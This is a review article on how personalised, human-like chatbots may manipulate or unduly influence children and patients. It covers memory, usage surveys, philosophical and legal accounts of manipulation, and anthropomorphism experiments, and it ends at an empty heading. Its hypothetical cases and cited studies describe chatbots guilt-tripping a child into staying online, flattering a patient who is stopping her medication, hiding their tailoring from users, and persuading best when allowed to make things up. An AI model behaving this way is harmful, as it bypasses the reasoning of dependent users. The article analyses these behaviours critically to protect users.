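# Manipulation and undue influence by personalised chatbots on children and patients

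## How chatbots come to know and befriend their users

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which. Many also adapt their replies to the individual user, and many have a name, a voice and a friendly manner. These features have raised worries, especially about children and patients, that a chatbot might manipulate people by changing what they believe or do in ways that bypass their reasoning, or that it might gain the undue influence a trusted adviser can have over a dependent client.

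The history of chatbots begins with ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. ELIZA looked for keywords in what a person typed and turned the person's sentences into questions. The Cambridge philosopher Shevlin notes in *All too human?* that many students nonetheless found it easy to talk to and told it quite personal things. Researchers still speak of the ELIZA effect, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) define in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. Progress was slow for the next fifty years but sped up after 2017, when engineers began to build language models on a new design, the transformer. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022. Unlike ELIZA, most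 of its successors keep a record of a user from one session to the next.

### How a reply comes about

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes all the text so far, known as the context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the context and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of many small ones:

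P(reply | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

Training sets the numbers inside the model, and ordinary conversation does not change them, so the model itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. If Tuesday's replies reflect what the user wrote on Monday, other software has added that information to the model's context.

Before the user's message, a chatbot receives instructions from the operator, the company or institution that deploys it. The user normally never sees these instructions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, includes its own in full. The researchers had 992 adults talk with a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. They instructed the model to keep its replies short because brevity is "crucial for feeling like a conversation, not a lecture". In the personalised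 versions, they also instructed it to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, weave in personal details, and not state directly that it had a summary of past conversations. In its reasoning trace, the working text it generates before an answer, the model had to name each detail it was using, but the tailoring in the answer itself had to stay subtle.

Small changes to a chatbot's instructions can affect how it behaves. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the DeepMind team noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. They added an instruction against this and concluded from further internal trials that it worked. An operator could just as easily tell a model to escalate emotion, and users would see its replies but not the instruction.

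### How a chatbot adapts to one person

Stored memory is the most familiar way chatbots come to know their users. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five products, distinguishes two kinds. Persistent memory is a separate store of short facts, such as a user's job or illness, while chat history lets the system retrieve information from earlier conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Grok and the companion app Replika all have one or both, and memory is on by default in all six.

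Users seldom decide what a chatbot remembers about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT records of 80 regular users, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The records held 2,050 memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without an explicit request such as "remember" or "save". About half the entries (52%) contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. About 35% of the participants had health details in memory, although OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. The researchers detected requests by keyword, so they may have missed some that were worded differently, but hardly enough to change the finding that most entries were unrequested.

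Chatbots also store more about users than they show them. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues gave invented biographies to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, then questioned each product about them. On average, the memory that users can inspect contained about 20% fewer personal details than the products had stored. The study used only two invented people, so that figure is rough, but all five products still revealed some details after the researchers deleted everything.

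An operator can also give the chatbot a profile of the user in advance. Akbulut and colleagues had one group of participants fill in a questionnaire on personality, life events, health, politics, values and hobbies, and a language model turned each person's answers into a plain-English description. A high score on the psychological scale "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". The chatbot had this description in its context from the first message of the first day. Some commercial products similarly let users write a standing description of themselves or connect data from other apps. A hospital could build a profile from a patient's record, and a school could build one from a pupil's file.

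A chatbot can adapt to users without asking for their personal details. A message contains clues to its writer's age, schooling, mood and first language, and these clues affect the reply because they are part of the context. A child who asks about a medicine in short, misspelt sentences will tend to get a different answer from a nurse who asks in clinical terms. This adaptation needs no memory and leaves no record that the user could look up and correct.

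Ratings change the model itself rather than the context it is given. Users click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies, and the developer trains the model to give more replies of the preferred kind. Developers mostly pool the ratings of many people, which shapes the chatbot for everyone and is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. They can also use training to tailor a model to a particular user. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which users preferred models trained on user preference data to both untailored models and models that only had personal information added to their instructions.

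### Three sessions with one user

Suppose Ines, a fourteen-year-old with type 1 diabetes, uses a general-purpose assistant with memory. The table shows what the model's context contains each time she sends a message. The memory works as it did in the DeepMind experiment, though its participants were adults.

| Session | Operator's instructions | Stored summary | What Ines types |
|---|---|---|---|
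| Monday | Be friendly, keep replies short, tailor them to the user | Empty | Asks for help with homework on insulin; mentions that she has diabetes and injects in the school toilets so that nobody sees |
| Thursday | The same | Secondary-school pupil, probably 13 to 15; has type 1 diabetes; embarrassed to inject at school; got help with biology | Asks what to wear to a party; mentions a quarrel with her friend Carla |
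| Sunday night | The same | All of the above, and: has fallen out with Carla; worries about being left out | Asks whether she has to tell her doctor about the injections she missed |

On Monday the model has only the operator's instructions and Ines's own words to go on. When she leaves, the software sends the conversation back to a language model with an instruction to summarise it. The DeepMind version of that instruction calls for facts about the user and a neutral account of the conversation. It also calls for fine detail, such as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than just "likes fondue". Ines never gave her age, but the summary includes an estimate based on her homework.

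On Thursday the software places the summary ahead of Ines's first message. The chatbot can then suggest a jacket with an inside pocket for her insulin pen, even though she has not mentioned diabetes that day. This may well feel to her like the thoughtfulness of a friend.

By Sunday the software has merged its summary of Monday's conversation with the transcript of Thursday's. Only a paraphrase of a paraphrase remains of Monday's words, and in it a passing remark can be recorded as a lasting trait. A product that also searches the chat history might recover the original words. When Ines asks about her doctor, the model therefore receives her question together with the record of her embarrassment, her quarrel and her fear of being left out. A good reply could use all of that to help her raise a difficult subject at her next appointment, but a reply could also use it to make it easier for her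 to keep quiet.

### Human-like cues and the products that use them

Memory makes a chatbot seem attentive, and designers deliberately add other cues. Freire and colleagues list names, voices, faces, conversational turn-taking, emotional language and first-person speech. Companion products add small talk about the user's day, statements of feeling ("I missed you") and promises of care; Shevlin quotes Replika's offer of an "AI companion who cares". Human-like framing refers to these design choices. Users anthropomorphise a chatbot when they attribute human feelings, thoughts or intentions to it, in response to such framing or sometimes without any encouragement.

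People may sense a mind behind a chatbot's fluent, responsive language even when they know it is a program. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression fades quickly with the early chatbot ELIZA but survives long contact with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a longer-lasting impression does not prove that the model has a mind and could be a stronger ELIZA effect.

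It is hard to tell how literally users mean what they say about a chatbot's feelings. Shevlin distinguishes ironic anthropomorphism, in which users make believe as readers or game players do, from sincere anthropomorphism, and expects the sincere kind to do more harm. Evidence that some users are sincere came in early 2023, when Replika suspended its erotic role-play and users mourned. "They took away my best friend," one wrote. Shevlin considers many such reports sincere but acknowledges that users vary greatly and that there is little systematic data.

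Chatbots differ in how much they come to know and befriend their users. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot answer questions and do tasks, usually in a friendly first person. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell friendship, romance or conversation with a character, whose personality the company or the user may choose. AI toys put a chatbot inside a doll or stuffed animal, often with a voice and a face. Health assistants answer medical questions or guide patients through care, and therapy chatbots such as Woebot offer exercises and conversation for people with psychological problems.

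These categories describe what a product is for, but people do not always use it that way. Shevlin uses the term "indirect" social AI for cases where people come to rely on a tutoring, life-coaching or therapy program for company. ChatGPT also fits this category, since OpenAI did not develop or market it as a friend. Rules that cover only companion apps may miss such cases.

### How many people use them, and for what

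The newest figures on American children come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used a chatbot, as had 73% of thirteen-year-olds. Nearly half of teenagers (47%) and a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used one at least weekly. Only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot", and only 4% of all the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without.

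Teenagers use chatbots mostly for practical purposes. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. They found that 57% had used a chatbot to look for information and 54% for schoolwork, compared with 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, reports a much higher figure than that 12% in *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), with more than half of middle and high school students using AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed.

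The two results are less contradictory than they look. Using a chatbot while stressed is a broader category than seeking emotional support from it. It would include the fifteen-year-old in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) who kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether his grades would be fine. The samples also differ. The charity questioned more than 5,500 students, but in 21 schools and districts enrolled with the Jed Foundation (2026), not a random selection.

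A third survey supports a figure closer to Pew's. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of a representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, surveyed in November 2025, had sought mental health advice from a chatbot. A similar survey a year earlier found 13.1% (The Washington Times, 2026). Of those who had sought advice, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 91.7% found it somewhat or very helpful.

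Many adults ask chatbots about health, but few use them for companionship. In an early 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026), 32% of American adults said they had used AI for health information in the past year, with 29% asking about physical health and 16% about mental health. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 20% of adults ever use chatbots for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. KFF's health figure is probably higher in large part because "health information" is a broader term than "medical advice".

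Many of these adults are patients. In a West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, one in four used AI for health information, and more than half of those users turned to it before or after seeing a doctor (HealthDay, 2026). Others use it in place of a doctor. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past month, 27% said they did not want to pay for a visit and 14% said they could not.

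### Why children and patients

Digital safety researchers treat everyone under 18 as an "at-risk user". Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) give two reasons in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of 100 studies: young people's stage of development and social situation expose them to more harm, and they have even less power than adults against the companies that design the technology. Most patients are adults, but illness can bring fear, pain and fatigue, and patients often depend on advice they cannot check themselves.

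Parents and teachers are normally responsible for noticing when a child gets bad advice, as clinicians are for patients. A private conversation with a chatbot can happen without their knowledge. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it.

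## When persuasion becomes manipulation or undue influence

When Ines asked on Sunday night whether she had to tell her doctor about her missed injections, almost any answer would have influenced her. Influence is an ordinary part of conversation, and most of it wrongs nobody. Whether it is acceptable depends largely on how it works. The table shows five ways of pushing Ines towards telling her doctor, which is what is best for her.

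| Kind of influence | How it works | What might happen with Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons that the person can think about and evaluate | The chatbot explains that her doctor may prescribe too much insulin if nobody mentions the skipped injections |
| Nudging | Changes how the options appear without closing any off | The chatbot drafts a message to the clinic, so that she only has to press "send" |
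| Deception | Plants a false belief | The chatbot tells her that the clinic already knows |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or impairs reasoning instead of engaging it | The chatbot brings up her quarrel with Carla and remarks that people who keep secrets end up alone |
| Coercion | Leaves only one option that a reasonable person would take | The operator threatens to tell her classmates about her diabetes unless she owns up |

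The remark about Carla has nothing to do with insulin. If it influences Ines, it does so by appealing to her worry about being left out, which the software has stored.

"Persuasion" without an adjective covers any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion and deception as one kind of manipulation. A chatbot that proves persuasive in an experiment may therefore have made good arguments without manipulating anyone.

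Nudges are the most disputed of the five. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), Robert Noggle describes a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, which may make them more likely to choose it. Some defenders of nudging argue that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), judge nudges case by case. They do not count a nutrition label as manipulative, because it helps people reflect. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level probably does manipulate its customers, because it exploits a bias that the customers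 do not notice, though they add that this might still be justified.

### Process harm and outcome harm

The remark about Carla still seems wrong even if it helps Ines by getting her to her doctor. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues capture this by distinguishing process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in how one party influences another, and on their view manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does, and manipulation may or may not cause it. Some laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, focus mainly on outcomes.

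Susser and colleagues consider the harm to a person's decision-making process fundamental. They argue that even someone manipulated into eating better and exercising is left unable to understand their own choices. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who says manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim. Their objection separates a moral complaint about a chatbot's methods from a factual claim about its effects on users, without making manipulation acceptable.

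The two harms also need different evidence. Researchers can find guilt-tripping replies by reading a chatbot's output, but that doesn't tell them whether the replies had any effect. If an experiment shows that users changed their minds, researchers may still not know whether they did so for good reasons. Google DeepMind measured both the tactics and the changes in its experiments on manipulation, and found that how often a chatbot used the tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

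### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. The weaknesses include biases that nearly everyone shares, as well as personal fears, money troubles and illness. One of their examples is a psychiatrist who runs an advertisement that could be entirely true, but shows it only to people suspected of having depression, and only at the hours when they are likely to feel worst.

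The hidden-influence account explains why memory and personalisation worry people, but it requires more than concealment. In the DeepMind experiment on personalised relationship advice, the chatbot was told not to mention the summary it was working from, which hid the tailoring from users. Under this account, that would be manipulation only if the tailoring also exploited a weakness.

Some manipulation is open, which is a difficulty for the account. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk also argues that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it, which would put the burden on victims to be more alert. Susser and colleagues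 partly answer this second objection by saying that attempted secrecy is what matters and that discovery only prevents the attempt from succeeding. Their answer does not help with the father, who never attempted secrecy.

On the hidden-influence account, a chatbot without intentions cannot manipulate anyone. Its operator can, by using the chatbot as a tool.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) instead defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters little to the choice. This account covers open guilt trips as long as the guilt is excessive. It also fits Noggle's observation that, in everyday life, people often manipulate their friends and loved ones.

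Pressure is harder for Noggle to explain. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote a standard history of informed consent, describe a patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with a doctor who has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient is not convinced that the drug is best, but may have no false belief or misplaced emotion, since the doctor really would be upset. Noggle therefore widened the account in a 2025 book to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. It is debatable whether all pressure works that way, since the patient could sensibly decide that staying on good terms with the doctor is a good enough reason to take the drug.

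Whether a chatbot can manipulate on Noggle's account depends on whose standards decide if a belief or emotion is faulty. Noggle's 1996 version concerns what the influencer is trying to do, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, takes it to require intention, so a program without intentions would not qualify. Other philosophers ask whether the resulting belief or emotion is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it. That version is easier to apply to a machine, because an observer can check whether a user came away with a false belief or an unfounded fear.

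Klenk proposes that someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something and choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. A salesman who flatters a customer, and would do so just as readily if the car were useless to them, is manipulating them even if the car suits them perfectly. Klenk first called this carelessness but changed the term to indifference, explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" made people think of lazy manipulators rather than scheming ones.

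Indifference fits software better than deceit does. A system that keeps whichever messages hold users longest does so regardless of whether they inform anyone. The definition still includes an aim, so applying it requires deciding whether a trained program has aims or only its developer does. It is also very broad. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate small children when they get them to do things without appealing to reasons, and adds that this is often fine. On this account, a chatbot can be manipulative without having done anything wrong.

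### The problem of intent

The three accounts disagree about chatbots because it is doubtful that a chatbot has intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to handle this problem. One can drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and conclude that software never manipulates. One can also say that software manipulates in a looser sense, adopt Klenk's test of indifference, or attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

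Human manipulators do not always know what they are doing. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan never consciously intends this. If Joan is manipulating her relatives, then manipulation does not require a conscious plan. But Joan still has a mind and motives, which a chatbot may lack, so her case does not settle whether a chatbot can manipulate people.

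Intent is a practical concern for lawyers because, as Krook (2025) notes in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, it may be impossible to prove in a criminal court that an AI system had criminal intent. Krook describes manipulation as a combination of intention, incentive and deniability, but allows the incentive to come from outside the system, such as from a company that earns more when people talk for longer. Even then, there may be no guilty person, because manipulation can emerge from training and system design without any malicious instruction, as Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*.

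It is therefore most useful to separate what happened to the user from who is to blame. A reply that changes someone's mind by bypassing or impairing their reasoning has manipulated them in the sense that matters for protecting them. Whether an operator planned this, neglected to prevent it or could not have foreseen it bears on the operator's responsibility. The drawback of this approach is that "manipulation" sounds less accusatory than it does in ordinary use.

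### Undue influence in research and medicine

These accounts all focus on the method of influence. But words that would be harmless from a stranger can be hard to resist from a doctor, and the idea of undue influence is meant to account for that difference. Influence is undue when it makes a decision less than voluntary, typically because one party trusts or depends on the other.

A well-known definition of undue influence in research ethics comes from the Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*. An American national commission wrote it in 1979 to set out principles for research on human beings. Under the report, valid consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness. Coercion destroys voluntariness through an overt threat of harm, while undue influence does so through an excessive or improper reward "or other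 overture" made to obtain compliance.

The commission added that ordinarily acceptable inducements may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. A free hotel room, for example, is a much stronger lure for a volunteer who sleeps outdoors than for one with a home. The commission's discussion of diminished autonomy covered both children and patients, since the capacity to decide for oneself develops with age and can be lost through illness. Its two examples of undue influence were using a close relative's control over someone to steer that person's choice and threatening to take away health care that the person has a right to. But it admitted that nobody can say precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

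Patients often want advice, so doctors cannot solve the problem of undue influence by keeping their opinions to themselves. In *Choosing how to decide*, Abernethy (2026) discusses end-of-life decisions, an especially difficult setting where some ethicists think doctors should not recommend anything. Abernethy argues that a recommendation is not undue influence if the patient has knowingly chosen to receive one. Abernethy also requires the clinician to aim at the choice that best fits the patient's own values, disclose conflicts of interest and explain how the discussion might sway the patient. Patients must be able to change their minds about the arrangement at any time without being punished.

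Few health chatbots come close to meeting Abernethy's conditions, though an operator might make the same argument because users who sign up have also asked for advice. Users normally cannot see the operator's instructions, and they can hardly agree to a method of influence they don't know about. Abernethy also considers three reasons a patient's agreement might not count, even with a human doctor: the patient may defer automatically to authority, lack important information, or want to seem like a "good patient" in the hope of better care. The last seems less likely with a chatbot, unless the user thinks that it has feelings to hurt or that a clinic runs it.

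The opposite danger is seeing undue influence whenever a vulnerable person makes a surprising choice. The writer Sarah Skwire accused two economists of contempt for poorer consumers because they treated choices they disliked as evidence of manipulation. A patient who declines an operation after talking to a chatbot may simply have understood the risks.

### Undue influence in the law of equity

English courts have dealt with undue influence for centuries under equity, a body of rules developed to correct unfair results in the ordinary law. The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2001. It combined eight appeals, most of them about wives who had offered the family home as security for their husbands' business debts and later said their husbands had improperly influenced them.

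A person who wants to undo such a transaction can try to prove improper pressure directly, but this is often impossible because it happened in private. The court may therefore infer undue influence if the person placed trust and confidence in the other party and the transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives such as affection or generosity do not readily account for it. The other party must then show that the person decided freely, for example by pointing to independent advice.

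The law presumes influence in some relationships, such as those between parent and child or doctor and patient. It presumes that the influence was undue only if the transaction also calls for an explanation. Otherwise, every birthday present from a child to a parent would look suspicious. A patient's gift of a house to a doctor would raise this presumption, but a box of chocolates would not.

A chatbot that someone trusts as a friend or carer only partly fits this pattern. It is not a parent or a doctor, so the user would have to show actual trust and confidence. That might not be difficult for a person who has confided in a companion app every night for a year. A health assistant is closer to one of the standard relationships because people ask it for the kind of advice doctors give, but a doctor's professional duties do not apply to it.

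The need for a transaction is a bigger obstacle. Equity can undo a gift or a contract, such as a transfer of savings or an expensive subscription, but there is no transaction to undo when a child stays up until two in the morning or a patient stops taking a medicine. A chatbot also owns nothing, so any claim would have to be against the operator or whoever else received the money. *Etridge* offers a loose parallel. The banks had not pressed the wives themselves, but the Lords held that when a wife guarantees her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure she understands what she is signing. An operator is much closer to its own chatbot than a bank is to a customer's husband, but it is an open question whether a court would extend the doctrine to operators.

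As a moral test, though, equity has an advantage over most definitions of manipulation. Its presumption of undue influence doesn't require proof that the stronger party meant harm, so it can apply where intentions are unclear. It also takes into account independent advice, which many young users lack. McBain and colleagues found that most of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it.

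### Four cases

The definitions are easier to judge when they have to sort particular conversations.

A man of seventy uses a chatbot that helps patients with diabetes keep to their treatment. He has told it that he wants to be fit enough to walk his grandson to school, and when he says he cannot face his evening walk, it reminds him of the boy. This appeal to emotion is open, and the emotion is appropriate because his grandson is one of his own reasons for looking after himself. The reminder is therefore not manipulative if manipulation means hidden influence or inducing a faulty mental state. Under Klenk's test, the answer depends on why the developers chose this kind of reminder. It is not manipulative if they chose it because it helps patients see why the treatment matters, but it is if they chose it only because mentions of family raised the number of completed walks.

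The reminder does not look like undue influence either. The Belmont commission's warning about close relatives concerns their controlling influence, and the grandson has no control here. It would be different if the coach told the man that the boy would be ashamed of him, or mentioned the boy whenever the man hesitated to buy an upgrade. The coach would then be exploiting his affection for a purpose he had not chosen.

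A lonely thirteen-year-old girl says goodnight to her companion chatbot, and it replies that it will be sad if she leaves. She can see the emotional appeal, but if the operator profits from longer conversations, she may not see that. It is therefore unclear whether the reply is manipulative under the hidden-influence account. It is more clearly manipulative under Noggle's account because, assuming the program feels nothing, her guilt is misplaced. The reply also resembles the emotional blackmail of a friend who sulks, and it gives her no good reason to stay awake.

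An adult who treats the companion as a character in a story might find the same line charming. The Belmont Report's point about vulnerability explains the difference, because a small inducement can strongly influence a child who has nobody else to talk to. The law of equity is less helpful here because losing an hour's sleep is not a transaction.

A hospital is recruiting patients for a drug trial, and the trial's sponsor pays the hospital for each person who joins. The hospital's consent assistant, a chatbot that explains the trial and answers questions, puts the benefits first and the risks further down. Everything it states is true. If the hospital chose that order to increase enrolment, this is close to a textbook case of hidden influence, because patients don't know about the fee or the effect of the order. On Noggle's account, the order draws their attention to the wrong place. Klenk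 would object that the hospital chose it to increase recruitment rather than to help patients understand the trial.

A hospital could put benefits first innocently, since something has to come first, but the fee makes the choice suspicious. Telling patients about the fee would remove some of the secrecy, but the order might still sway them. Patients also depend on the hospital for their care, and joining may serve the hospital better than it serves them. These features lead courts of equity to suspect undue influence. The case raises no problem of intent, because people at the hospital made the decision.

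A woman with high blood pressure tells a chatbot that her tablets are slowly poisoning her and that she will stop taking them. The chatbot replies that her reasoning makes sense. This sycophancy is an unintended by-product of training on users' ratings.

She may suffer a stroke, so the possible outcome harm is as serious as in any of these cases. But no one intended to influence her, which rules out manipulation on the hidden-influence account and on Noggle's original one. Klenk's test could apply to the developer if the developer rewarded approval without caring whether the resulting replies gave users good reasons. Even then, it would be odd to say the chatbot steered her, since it only made her more confident in a belief she already held. She may trust the chatbot as much as a patient trusts a doctor, but nobody sought her compliance or gained from a transaction. The case is better described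 as bad advice from a defective product than as manipulation, and nobody needs to prove more than that to protect her.

### The argument to be tested

Krook argues that therapeutic chatbots become more capable of manipulating people as they become more human-like, because users trust them more and rely on them for personal advice.

1. Human-like framing raises users' trust in a chatbot.
2. Personalisation makes a chatbot's messages more effective.
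3. A perceived relationship with a chatbot adds pressure to do as it suggests.
4. The direction in which a chatbot pushes can depart from the user's interests.
5. Children and patients are less able to resist such influence than other people.
6. Therefore a chatbot's influence on children and patients can be undue.

The first three premises concern how strongly a chatbot influences users, and strong influence can be entirely proper, as it is with a good teacher. Evidence that users trust a chatbot also does not show that they rely on it, meaning that they act on its advice. Without the fourth premise, there would be little reason to expect harmful outcomes, though a manipulative method could still wrong the user.

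The fifth premise is a comparison with healthy adults, so evidence that chatbots influence children or patients is not enough to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it might be true because people with less understanding may be easier to trick, and people in desperate circumstances may be easier to pressure. But in a 2023 open letter that Krook quotes, academics warned that "everyone is vulnerable" to manipulation by chatbots. If healthy adults are just as easy to influence, the case for protecting children and patients in particular will have to rest on how much they stand to lose.

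## Does human-like framing make a chatbot more influential?

People who expect human-like framing to raise trust, as the first premise of the argument states, usually have a chain of psychological steps in mind. Li, Luximon and Zhang (2023), in *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism*, applied this idea to triage chatbots, which ask patients about their symptoms and direct them to a suitable doctor. In outline, the steps are:

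1. The chatbot displays a cue, such as a human face or the greeting "Nice to meet you".
2. The patient attributes human qualities to it.
3. The patient feels a social presence, a sense of being in touch with someone, as in a face-to-face conversation.
4. The patient trusts the chatbot.
5. The patient accepts it, which for Li and colleagues means being satisfied, being willing to disclose information and intending to use it again.

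An argument that a chatbot has undue influence must also show that people who accept the chatbot act on its advice. The early steps of this argument are much easier to demonstrate than the later ones.

### Why people treat programs as people

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes the best-known theory of the second step, in which three things determine how readily someone anthropomorphises.

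One factor is "elicited agent knowledge", or how easily ideas about people come to mind. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* explains that a pair of eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger this. Another factor is "effectance motivation", the wish to understand and explain how something behaves. The last is "sociality motivation", the wish for company. *All Too Human? Mapping and Mitigating the Risks from Anthropomorphic AI* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people whom researchers had made more aware of their loneliness saw vaguely human-shaped robots as markedly more human. The theory therefore predicts that the same chatbot will seem more like a person to a lonely user than to one with plenty of friends.

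A second line of research, known as "computers are social actors", began with experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues in the 1990s. Participants were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, although they knew they were dealing with machines. This suggests that a notice saying "I am an AI" will not stop people from responding socially. Later researchers have questioned whether people apply the same social rules to every machine. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues cite work from 2020 suggesting that how socially people behave depends on the cues a particular technology gives them. If so, designers have more control over the response than the original experiments implied.

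Neither theory predicts trust on its own, because the social rules people apply include being wary of flattery from salesmen.

### Anthropomorphic seduction

Peter, Riemer and West argue in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (2025) that these older theories understate the problem. In their view, users are not just imagining the human traits, because language models do communicate like humans, and often better than most. The models write persuasively, infer people's traits from their text, play roles convincingly and appear empathetic without having any empathy. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (2025), the three researchers write that advice not to anthropomorphise the models "will fall flat" because anyone can see their human-like qualities.

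They call the appeal of these qualities "anthropomorphic seduction". Users come to trust a chatbot enough to tell it highly personal things, and the chatbot can then use its persuasive skill on them. Their example is a trusted companion that casually recommends a product in conversation. They add that a chatbot has no moral inhibitions about deceiving people, and cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which its Claude 3 model was most persuasive when allowed to make things up.

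The argument's weakness is that most of this evidence concerns how well chatbots write. A chatbot might change minds because it can produce relevant facts in seconds, rather than because it seems human. The University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025) mentions a secret experiment on the discussion site Reddit in which AI bots were reportedly up to six times as persuasive as human users. Even if that figure is right, the bots and the human users made different arguments. To test whether human-like framing makes a difference, researchers would need to give people much the same content with more or fewer human-like cues.

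### Making a chatbot seem more human

Several experiments have done this, and they leave little doubt that cues affect how human a chatbot seems. Li and colleagues showed 103 people videos of an imaginary patient consulting six versions of a triage chatbot, which combined three appearances with two ways of speaking. The chatbot's wording affected ratings more than its appearance did. Human-like wording raised the average rating of how human the chatbot seemed from 3.76 to 4.83, and the rating of social presence from 4.41 to 5.41. Replacing the least human-like appearance with the most human-like one raised both by about half a point.

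In a much larger study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), people talked to a chatbot themselves. First, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious to some degree.

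The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because many people evidently tick a box for "conscious" without having thought about it. When asked to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned consciousness. They talked about the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

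For the second experiment, the team recruited 2,400 people in six countries and varied two sets of cues in the chatbot. The presentation cues included a name such as Alex, a human emoji instead of a robot, informal language and replies that arrived at uneven speeds. The sociability cues included warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions. On a five-point scale for human-likeness, the version with both sets scored 0.39 points higher than the version with neither. Either set alone added about 0.2 points. The combined effect was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not statistically significant in Egypt, India or Japan.

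### Does it also make people trust the chatbot?

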